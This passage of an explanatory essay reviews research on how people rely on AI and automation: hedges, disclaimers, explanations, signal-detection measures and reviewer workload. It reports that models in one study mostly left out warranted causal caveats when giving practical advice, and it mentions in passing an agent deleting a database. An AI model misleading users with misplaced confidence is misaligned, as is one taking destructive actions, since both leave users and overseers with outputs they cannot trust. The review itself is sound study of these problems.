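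The company that He and colleagues studied relied mainly on automated review to keep up. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% before the change to 84% by the end. AI reviewers can make mistakes that resemble human over-reliance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models check code for security flaws and gave them notes from another program, some of which were false. When a note wrongly listed a missing safeguard as present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. False alarms never significantly reduced their accuracy, because the models more often rechecked the code and disputed them.

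## How an AI assistant's wording changes what users accept

False notes misled the AI models in Liu and Gao's experiment, and people face a similar problem when an AI assistant describes how reliable its own reply is. Users may accept a wrong answer stated confidently and reject a right one surrounded by warnings. Their errors then depend partly on the assistant's wording, regardless of their own checking habits.

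An AI assistant's wording can make users more or less willing to accept its answers, help them tell right answers from wrong ones, or do both. Researchers can't separate these effects using only the overall rate of agreement, so the more useful experiments measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into an assistant and asks how to move out. The reply is: "You must give two months' notice. Your landlord then has 14 days to return the deposit." The notice period is in the lease, but the deposit deadline is not. The reply could end in any of these ways:

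| Behaviour | What the reply adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform confidence | Nothing |
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes, so please check important information." |
| Uncertainty only where it applies | "I'm not sure about the 14 days." |
| Account of what was checked | "The notice period is in clause 8. The lease gives no deadline for the deposit, and I haven't looked up the law." |

The disclaimer is a vague hedge that applies equally to both sentences, so the tenant has to check both or risk relying on an error. The specific hedge shows her that the deposit deadline needs checking, and the account of checks also lets her confirm the notice period in a few seconds.

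### Confident answers and explanations

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured the effect of confident answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI, while others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

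When the AI was right, people who saw its answers without hedges got 88.5% of the questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. The AI's answers also largely replaced people's own research. People who saw the unhedged answers said they had based only 19% of their responses on their own internet searches, compared with 93% for people without AI.

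Language models may sound confident partly because of how developers train them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the language models of the time seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The researchers also found that human ratings of the kind developers use in training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Training a model on such ratings may teach it to sound sure.

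Explanations might help, because a reader could notice a flaw in the reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so nobody could do especially well just by copying it.

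On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's recommendation and a confidence score they reached 89%, and adding an explanation left them at 88%. The average barely changed because the explanation had two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its answer in both cases.

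On the book reviews, by contrast, people who saw explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

Newer research on chatbots has found much the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or an inconsistent explanation, both of which give the reader something to compare with the answer.

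Explanations can help users tell right suggestions from wrong ones if they make checking much easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and if the suggestion was wrong, the route visibly passed through a wall.

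The drawn route made no notable difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. They also chose the right exit more often, so they had not simply become more reluctant to follow the AI. In further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when explanations were easier to follow or when correct answers paid more. This fits the earlier rule for when a check is worth making, since the drawn route makes checking easier and the higher payment increases its benefit.

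People can spot a wrong route through a maze by tracing it, but a wrong paragraph about tenancy law may read just as well as a right one. These results therefore support explanations that people can quickly check against something, such as a clause in a lease, more than they support longer explanations.

### Standing disclaimers

A disclaimer under every answer does not help users tell which answers are wrong, just as the valve light at Three Mile Island could not show that a valve was stuck. It may still correct a user who thinks the assistant is never wrong, but it would make her less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones. She may also stop noticing it, as people stop responding to an alarm that is usually false.

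More detailed warnings seem to have a similar weakness. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards described the risks either in general or for health questions, with or without explaining how the models produce those risks. Participants then looked at five sample health conversations and answered questions about their attitudes.

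The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and the cards about health reduced it further. But overall, they did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. People who scored higher on a short test of AI knowledge felt more confident after seeing the cards, while those who were less fond of analytical thinking felt less confident.

Lower trust may have been an improvement for some participants. Among those who saw only the disclaimer, participants with a poorer understanding of language models trusted them more. Nobody had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the cards would have helped people recognise bad advice, and people who feel able to decide do not necessarily decide well. Because the comparison group also saw a disclaimer, the experiment cannot show what effect the disclaimer had.

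### Hedges on some answers

Kim and colleagues also tested hedges that appeared on only half of the AI's answers. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's. Its last column gives the d′ calculated from these percentages, treating accepted right answers as caught faults and accepted wrong answers as false alarms.

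| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (matches arose independently) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
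| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

In the first-person group, people accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones when the answers were hedged. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, barely changed, so the hedge mainly shifted their threshold for accepting an answer. With impersonal hedges, people rejected many more right answers, and their d′ fell.

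First-person hedges look better when whole groups are compared. People who saw them answered 72.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never hedged. Their d′ was higher even for answers without a hedge. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Any better discrimination had to come from how people responded to the hedges. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own internet searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Seeing the AI hedge sometimes may have made them more careful in general, though the groups did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall.

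The researchers describe the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory, so small differences in d′ mean little. First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system to 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25. Hedging so often could drive people away from an assistant that is usually right, replacing over-reliance with under-reliance.

More detailed displays of uncertainty have not clearly worked better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each other group saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word that showed the model's uncertainty when generating it.

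Shading words to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI more. They accepted 89% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% for people who saw no display of uncertainty. The other displays did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences, and no display made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

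People who saw scores for each step clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty. They also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the display clear enough to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. If so, people were partly relying on the model's estimate of its own reliability instead of evidence from outside the model.

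### Whether stated confidence matches the errors

A specific hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI made mistakes on eight of the 50 reviews in each set, and seven of the eight were among the 25 reviews where it was least confident. Checking 25 reviews at random would have covered four of the mistakes on average.

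Only one of the 25 high-confidence recommendations was wrong, so a reader could reasonably accept those with little checking. If someone had placed the hedges at random, about four of the 25 unhedged recommendations would have been wrong. Badly placed hedges can therefore do more harm than no hedges, because a reader who takes the lack of a hedge as reassurance may check less without good reason.

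Expressing uncertainty in the right places can make users doubt an answer without helping them find the correct one. Bansal and colleagues showed people arguments for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low, and for only the recommended answer when it was high. People agreed with the AI less on the low-confidence items, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

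*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides better evidence for matching an assistant's wording to its confidence. It used explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the models were right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people were better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiments measured what people believed about the answers, but not whether they acted on them.

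The researchers in that study supplied the wording, but an assistant has to produce its own. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence scores using separate test data before they could use them. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models' estimates often remain overconfident, and they did not try to select accurate estimates for their experiment. This may be one reason their displays had so little effect, so their results are weak evidence that accurate hedges are ineffective.

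Recent models can express suitable doubt but do not do so consistently. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI. Each scenario described a correlation that did not establish cause and effect, for example because there was no comparison group. The right response was to point this out and withhold judgement about the cause.

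When the request sounded academic, the models included the appropriate caution about cause and effect in 91.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. When it sounded like a request for practical advice about the same data, they included it in 6.7% to 18.3%. Among practical requests for a specific recommendation or a rationale, one of 200 responses included it. A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider cause and effect restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases.

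The evidence was equally weak in both versions, so the models had no better grounds for an answer when they left out the caution. A manager who had seen caveats in replies to academic questions might wrongly take their absence from business advice as a sign of stronger evidence. However, Okumura tested only one kind of caution and did not measure how users reacted.

### An account of what was checked

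An assistant can say what its answer is based on instead of estimating how likely the answer is to be right. Telling the tenant "I haven't looked up the law" is useful even if the assistant has no idea how likely the 14-day deadline is to be right. She can also check some of what the assistant tells her, such as whether clause 8 contains the notice period.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applies this idea to engineering by dividing a project into small units of work and recording, for each one, what the result must satisfy, how someone will check it and what happens if the evidence falls short. In a trial on part of an aircraft wing, an AI wrote a program to generate the part's geometry, which passed all 23 automatic checks. A later calculation gave favourable stress values for the part. But the engineers had specified in advance what evidence would show that the calculation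 was precise enough, and the evidence they had was insufficient. The stress criteria therefore went to an engineer for judgement instead of counting as passed.

A report saying only that the stress was within limits would have been true but misleading. The record showed the gap because it distinguished a good result from good evidence for it. Tan also warns that a check can work perfectly and still not cover the whole requirement. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants encountered this problem when code that ignored refunds passed every automatic check. A list of what the checks covered is therefore much more informative than "all checks passed".

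If an assistant reports that another AI model agreed with its answer, that agreement offers less reassurance than an independent reviewer's would, because the two models may tend to make the same mistakes. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors.

Tan did not test whether such records change what people accept. The maze experiments and the findings on cited sources suggest that the records could help people tell correct answers from wrong ones by making answers easier to check. But the participants who saw a score for each reasoning step checked less themselves, and a list of completed checks might have the same effect. An experiment could compare replies with and without such a list and count the errors people catch, both in the items the list covers and in those it omits.

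### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to acknowledge when it does not know something. The company also treats needless caveats and warnings as a fault rather than a safe default. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

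Similarly, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could be serious. OpenAI prefers a confident right answer to a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one. The spec also discourages language that could foster emotional reliance on the assistant.

This ranking implies a rule for when to hedge. If an answer is wrong with probability p, a hedge on a wrong answer prevents harm worth W, and a hedge on a right answer costs R in lost usefulness, hedging is worthwhile when

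p × W > (1 − p) × R

If a hedge prevents nine times as much harm on a wrong answer as it causes on a right one, the assistant should hedge any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A disclaimer on every answer would make sense only if every answer had more than that chance of being wrong. The rule also requires a reasonable estimate of this chance, which has been difficult to get from models.

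Both documents state what the companies intend and are not evidence of what the models do or how users respond. In Okumura's results, when models from both companies were asked for practical advice, they usually left out a caution that the evidence called for. Training may also work against the stated aims if the people who rate answers still prefer ones that sound certain.

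## Can complacency be traded against distrust?

When an AI assistant hedged its answers, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The one-scale view predicts this trade-off whenever people become more suspicious. If the trade-off always occurred, an employer could not reduce complacency without causing people to reject more good work. It does occur, but under narrower conditions than the one-scale view suggests.

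### When the trade-off is real

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. She can't get more information, and she spends the same time on each output. Some good outputs look doubtful and some wrong ones look fine, so she discriminates between them imperfectly (d′ = 1). She can change only her threshold, which is how doubtful an output must look before she rejects it.

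| Reviewer | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting, d′ = 1 | 37 | about 48 |
| Suspicious, d′ = 1 | 16 | 285 |
| Better at telling them apart, d′ = 2 | 18 | about 48 |

She catches 21 more errors by becoming more suspicious, but she also rejects about 237 more good outputs, or roughly 11 for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 11 times as harmful as a needless rejection. With a d′ of 2, she could instead halve the trusting reviewer's misses without rejecting any more good outputs.

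The trade-off therefore holds when people must decide on the evidence they already have, without extra time or attention, and are equally suspicious of everything. The alarm experiments came close to these conditions when students could not check the containers. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared among students who could check them.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI, and later researchers have used it to measure thresholds and discrimination separately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to solve puzzles by judging whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present, but did not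 significantly change their discrimination (d′) or overall accuracy. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". The shift was not necessarily harmful, because people without AI had been very reluctant to report a theme. It was also a shift in the threshold for reporting themes, not for spotting the AI's mistakes, so it does not show that people accepted more bad advice.

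Greater suspicion can make reviewers reject far more than 11 good outputs for each extra error they catch. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, always with evidence that would expose an error. They attached increasingly detailed accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked each recommendation. Without any account, the reviewing models already caught 99.3% of the errors, so they had almost no room to improve. But the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two of the five models barely changed, and people might react differently, but any reviewer who already catches nearly every error has little to gain from more suspicion.

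Some people would do better with less suspicion. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. This corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. The AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people ended up with the right answer in about

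0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13 ≈ 17.5

of them. They would have been right in 21 if they had always sided with the AI, although they would then have accepted all its wrong advice too.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the task. On the hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they should have taken much more of its advice. On a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral. Moving it would have done little good, so they needed to get better at recognising which advice was wrong.

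### Missing errors through inattention

The trusting reviewer looks at every output but accepts them too readily. Another reviewer might have a d′ of 2 but read only a random half of the outputs and accept the rest unread, perhaps because other work keeps interrupting her. She would catch about 16 of the 50 errors and reject about 24 good outputs. If she became more suspicious, she would reject more of what she read but still miss the roughly 25 errors in the unread half.

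The laboratory monitoring experiments are the strongest evidence that complacency can have this cause. People missed most of an unchanging routine's failures only when they had other tasks to do, and those given a much worse routine did not monitor it significantly better.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite failures, but notes that people may also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. Someone with these motives could accept an output she doubts, and trusting the AI less would not give her more time to check it.

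The evidence from accidents is weaker, because nobody can tell whether the crew of Flight 401 would have watched the altimeter if they had trusted the autopilot less. Three Mile Island is a better example of under-reliance without distrust, since the operators cut back the emergency pumps after misinterpreting the rising water level.

Trust can still affect attention. The more suspicious students in Skitka's experiment followed fewer wrong instructions, and suspicion can lead people to check if they have time.

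### The work that suspicion creates

Suspicion might persuade the reviewer who reads half the outputs to read all 1,000. If her working day stays the same length, she can then spend only half as long on each. Suppose that every extra minute gives her equally good, independent evidence about an output. Her discrimination then grows with the square root of the time t that she spends on it:

d′ = k√t

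where k is a constant. Halving the time lowers her d′ from 2 to about 1.4. If she still rejects about 24 good outputs in total, she will catch about 15 errors, one fewer than when she read only half. Real work may not follow this formula. Reading everything quickly would be better if most errors were obvious at a glance, and much worse if each took half an hour to find.

The alarm experiments support this argument best, because extra work made students check less and increased the risk of both failures. Reviewers at the software company that tripled its code output also seem to have had limited capacity, but there is no sign that they had used it up checking code out of suspicion.

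*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more alerts automatically when the people reviewing them are overloaded. The system is meant to help tired operators who have begun to ignore a display with too many false alarms. But the paper acknowledges that taking over more of the work could teach operators to approve things without examining them. No one has tested whether the system would improve their reviewing.

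No experiment in these cases followed the whole sequence in which greater suspicion creates extra work and the extra work weakens checking. The Berlin students who had seen an early failure checked more afterwards without taking significantly longer, so suspicion need not overload people who have time to spare. Overload is more likely for a reviewer who is already struggling to keep up.

### Both failures in the same person

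The trusting reviewer accepts 37 wrong outputs and rejects about 48 good ones, so a single threshold can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance. Finding both failures in one person is therefore not evidence against the trade-off. But if the two failures tend to occur in different kinds of case, and the reviewer can tell those kinds apart, she can become more suspicious of one and less suspicious of the other.

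Suppose 500 of the outputs are on unfamiliar topics and contain 45 of the 50 errors. The reviewer's d′ is 1 on every topic. If she rejects 10% of the good outputs on all topics, she catches about 19 errors and rejects 95 good outputs. If she instead rejects 18% of the good outputs on unfamiliar topics and 1% of the others, she catches about 24 errors and rejects 87 good outputs. Both failures become less common, although she is no better at judging any individual output.

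The best evidence for such patterns comes from medical imaging. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI helped radiologists when its predictions were close to zero but made them less accurate when its predictions were visibly uncertain.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams that answered questions with help from two AIs. The teams failed to adopt correct AI advice (under-reliance) in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. They abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice (over-reliance) in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, and under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI supported a team's own wrong answer. Teams might have reduced under-reliance by being more suspicious whenever an AI agreed with them, but distrusting all AI advice could have made it worse.

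The differences between teams fit the one-scale view better. Strong teams tended to rely on the AIs too little and weak teams too much, so a warning that helped one team could have harmed another.

The evidence from alarms is mixed. Someone can ignore too many alarms and still rely too much on the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. The operators at Three Mile Island made both errors on the same morning, though a single accident cannot show how common this is. But people who distrust the alarms can also come to distrust the absence of one.

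### Experiments in which failures made people more careful

Seeing automation fail made the Berlin students less complacent, and people with several tasks monitored automation much better when its reliability varied.

This is good evidence that experience can counter complacency. A loss of trust probably contributed, although the Berlin students kept checking carefully after their trust had recovered. They also seem to have become more careful by looking at more evidence, which doesn't necessarily make people reject correct advice.

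The coding experiment supports the same conclusion. After seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, participants resolved more silent defects but did not make extra checks more often. This looks more like getting better at telling faulty code from sound code than becoming more suspicious, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

Variable reliability kept people alert, but this effect is harder to interpret because average reliability cannot explain it. Deliberately making a real system unreliable would also cause the failures that supervisors are supposed to prevent.

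These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that complacency can be changed than that reducing it increases distrust. A small increase in needless rejections could still have gone unnoticed, especially in the smaller groups. The benefits were also narrow, since practice with silent failures did not help the Berlin students reject wrong diagnoses.

### How the settings differ

How far people can avoid the trade-off between complacency and distrust depends on how much time they have, how often the machine is wrong and how much effort a check takes. The table gives a rough comparison, but individual tasks vary widely.

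| Setting | Time to decide | How often the machine is wrong | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit | Seconds to minutes | Rarely on a normal flight, though some warnings often sound needlessly | A glance at another instrument, if someone is free to look |
| Control room | Minutes to hours | Serious faults are rare, but many alarms may be lit at once | Low if an instrument shows the fault, high if none does |
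| Clinic | Usually minutes per case | Varies by tool, and many marks may be on healthy scans | Often close to the cost of reading the scan without AI |
| Software | Often hours or days | Varies by task, and reviewers seldom know the rate | High if the reviewer has to work out what to test |

The trade-off is most pressing in a cockpit when a pilot has only seconds to act on a warning, because waiting for more evidence may mean responding too late. But on Flight 401 the crew had several minutes in which one of them could have watched the altimeter, so they did not have to choose between trusting the autopilot and rejecting it.

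The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to find the fault, but changing their threshold for trusting the valve light would not have made it informative. They needed a better instrument, or training that helped them interpret the other readings.

Clinics probably face the most persistent trade-off. A radiologist can spend longer on a mammogram, but some cancers do not show up on it. She must still decide whether to recall the woman, and a lower threshold will bring more healthy women back for tests. Better images or additional tests could help her distinguish cancer from healthy tissue, but would cost more.

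A programmer can often run another test or ask for an explanation before accepting a change, so she has more ways to tell good changes from bad ones. She can also undo many mistakes later. But these advantages shrink when she has twice as many changes to review, and she may be unable to recover a database that an agent deletes.

### Measuring both failures

An employer may know only how often people accept a machine's output. Three reviewers could each reject about 60 of the same 1,000 outputs and do very different work:

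| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Good outputs rejected | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects at random | 3 | 57 | 94% |
| d′ = 1 | 13 | 48 | 94% |
| d′ = 2 | 28 | 32 | 94% |

A perfect reviewer would agree with the AI 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement need not mean complacency. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be right 95% of the time, more often than any of these reviewers.

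*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance more strictly, as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Measuring this requires separate results for right and wrong advice, because a single average can hide a gap between the two. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it got wrong.

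Agreement is also weak evidence of reliance if the person would have given the same answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore leaves out cases where someone's first answer already matched the AI's. It uses two measures for the rest:

- Relative AI-reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

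The 34% and 80% that Berger and colleagues found are measures of this kind. Collecting them usually requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which takes time and might change how they use the advice. Wiczorek and colleagues instead compared people's thresholds in blocks with and without warning signals to see how far the signals moved the thresholds.

These measures do not account for how much harm each mistake does. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's, and divides people's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if she had to follow the AI as often as people did. Discrimination loss is the further amount people lose by following it in the wrong cases.

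Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the performance they lost came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have addressed the smaller problem. The researchers had to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions.

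Signal detection measures can also mistake inattention for trust. Benk and Miller calculate the threshold as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs a reviewer rejects, and F is the share of good outputs she rejects. d′ measures how well she tells wrong outputs from good ones, and a higher c means she needs more evidence before rejecting something. In one example, a reviewer who reads every output has a d′ of 2 and a c of about 0.6. If she reads only half and accepts the rest unread, her results give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of 1.2. She appears to have become both less discerning and more trusting, although she judges the outputs she reads exactly as before. Researchers therefore also need to record what people examine.

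People's own reports of how thoroughly they checked can help a little. Dissanayake and colleagues found that 16 participants in the coding experiment resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On a five-point scale, these participants rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on average for the defect they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more thoroughly than others, so the ratings were more useful for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing people. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones.

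In ordinary work, nobody may know which of the accepted outputs were wrong. Measuring misses therefore requires enough cases with known answers to give a reliable result. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 cases contain only 50 errors. A reviewer who missed 37 of them would have a miss rate of 74%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* also proposes measuring the time each case takes and the number of errors caught relative to the available reviewing capacity. Without these measures, a team that had only spent twice as long on each case could appear to have improved its judgement.

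## Designs that keep people engaged within the same workload

A design can make people catch more errors by making them reject more of everything or by giving them more to do, and its effect can also wear off. To judge a design, we need to know how many errors people catch with it, how much good output they reject, how much time and effort they spend, and whether the effect lasts, but few experiments measure all four.

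Time matters because many supervisors have none to spare. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. Automation does not always free up time. In Skitka's first experiment, students with an automated aid found the work as difficult as students without one did, and were no better at keeping their target lined up.

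Suppose a reviewer has 500 minutes for 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. If she treats them all alike, she can spend 30 seconds on each. If her d′ at this pace is 1 and she rejects 5% of the good outputs, or about 48, she will catch about 13 of the 50 errors. Any design that takes up some of her 500 minutes has to make up for the checking it displaces.

### Returning a task to manual control

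*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether people monitor an automated task better after doing it themselves for a while. As in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, an automated routine handled the engine gauges while participants did two other tasks by hand, this time for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes, then handed them back. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did this. The routine kept control throughout for the remaining participants.

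All the groups detected few of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that used it detected significantly more. The benefit outlasted the manual work, though the experiment ended about 40 minutes later. A higher detection rate also doesn't show whether people reported more faults that were not there.

If our reviewer spent 50 of her 500 minutes doing the AI's job herself, she would have 27 seconds left for each output. If her discrimination grows with the square root of the time she spends on each output, she would catch about 12 errors instead of 13, so even a small improvement in her attention would make up for the loss.

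In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used brain activity to decide when a tracking task should switch between automatic and manual control. They recorded 40 students' brain waves and calculated a ratio of faster waves to slower ones, which they treated as a measure of engagement. For half of the students, changes in this ratio triggered the switches. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as someone in the first group, regardless of their own brain waves.

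The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of performance. Among students who scored high on complacency potential, those whose own brain waves controlled the switching had better situation awareness. In a second experiment, students could press a button to get ten seconds of automation. They did worse on a resource management task and reported a higher workload than students who had the same switches without the button.

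These results do not contradict the 1996 experiment, because here only control of the tracking task changed. The system that students had to monitor for failures stayed automated. Ten minutes with the gauges might help people by reminding them how the readings normally behave, which they could not learn by steering a cursor.

Some airline pilots take back control on their own initiative. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) describes a survey of 273 pilots at one airline, in which 85.3% flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Some deliberately used simpler autopilot modes to stay involved, and others read each mode change aloud so that both pilots would notice it. Several were especially wary during mode changes, which they knew to be a common source of errors, and this is more useful than doubting the autopilot all the time.

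When programming the automation overloaded one pilot, the pilot's response was to "click off the autopilot and fly the airplane". The students with the button found that controlling the automation added to their workload, but they had to press it again every ten seconds, whereas a pilot can take over for a whole approach with one decision. The survey did not measure errors, so we can't tell from it whether these habits work.

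### Accountability for overall accuracy

In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students they would have to answer for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not reduce these errors.

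Which errors people make can also depend on what their employer holds them accountable for. If our reviewer's manager blames her for every error she misses but never counts the good outputs she rejects, it is safest for her to reject anything doubtful. Her manager could instead judge her on overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake. But when errors are rare, she could score well by accepting everything unread, so her manager would do better to weight each mistake by the harm it does.

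The benefit of accountability is less clear for professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing it made no significant difference to how airline pilots performed in a simulator. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so being questioned by an experimenter may add little. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more, but they may have differed from the others in many ways, so the finding does not show that an airline could improve checking by instilling that feeling.

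Accountability takes none of the reviewer's time in itself, but she needs time to act on it.

### Confidence shown case by case

People can't tell from a system's overall reliability which of its outputs are likely to be wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. All the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

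Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Stalls are a good measure of the overall benefit, because a pilot can stall by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice. If the display had only made pilots more suspicious, they would probably have avoided some stalls and caused others. Using the display also took little more than a glance. The experiment doesn't show whether pilots would still use it well after months of routine flights, since it covered 28 approaches with far more ice than most pilots meet.

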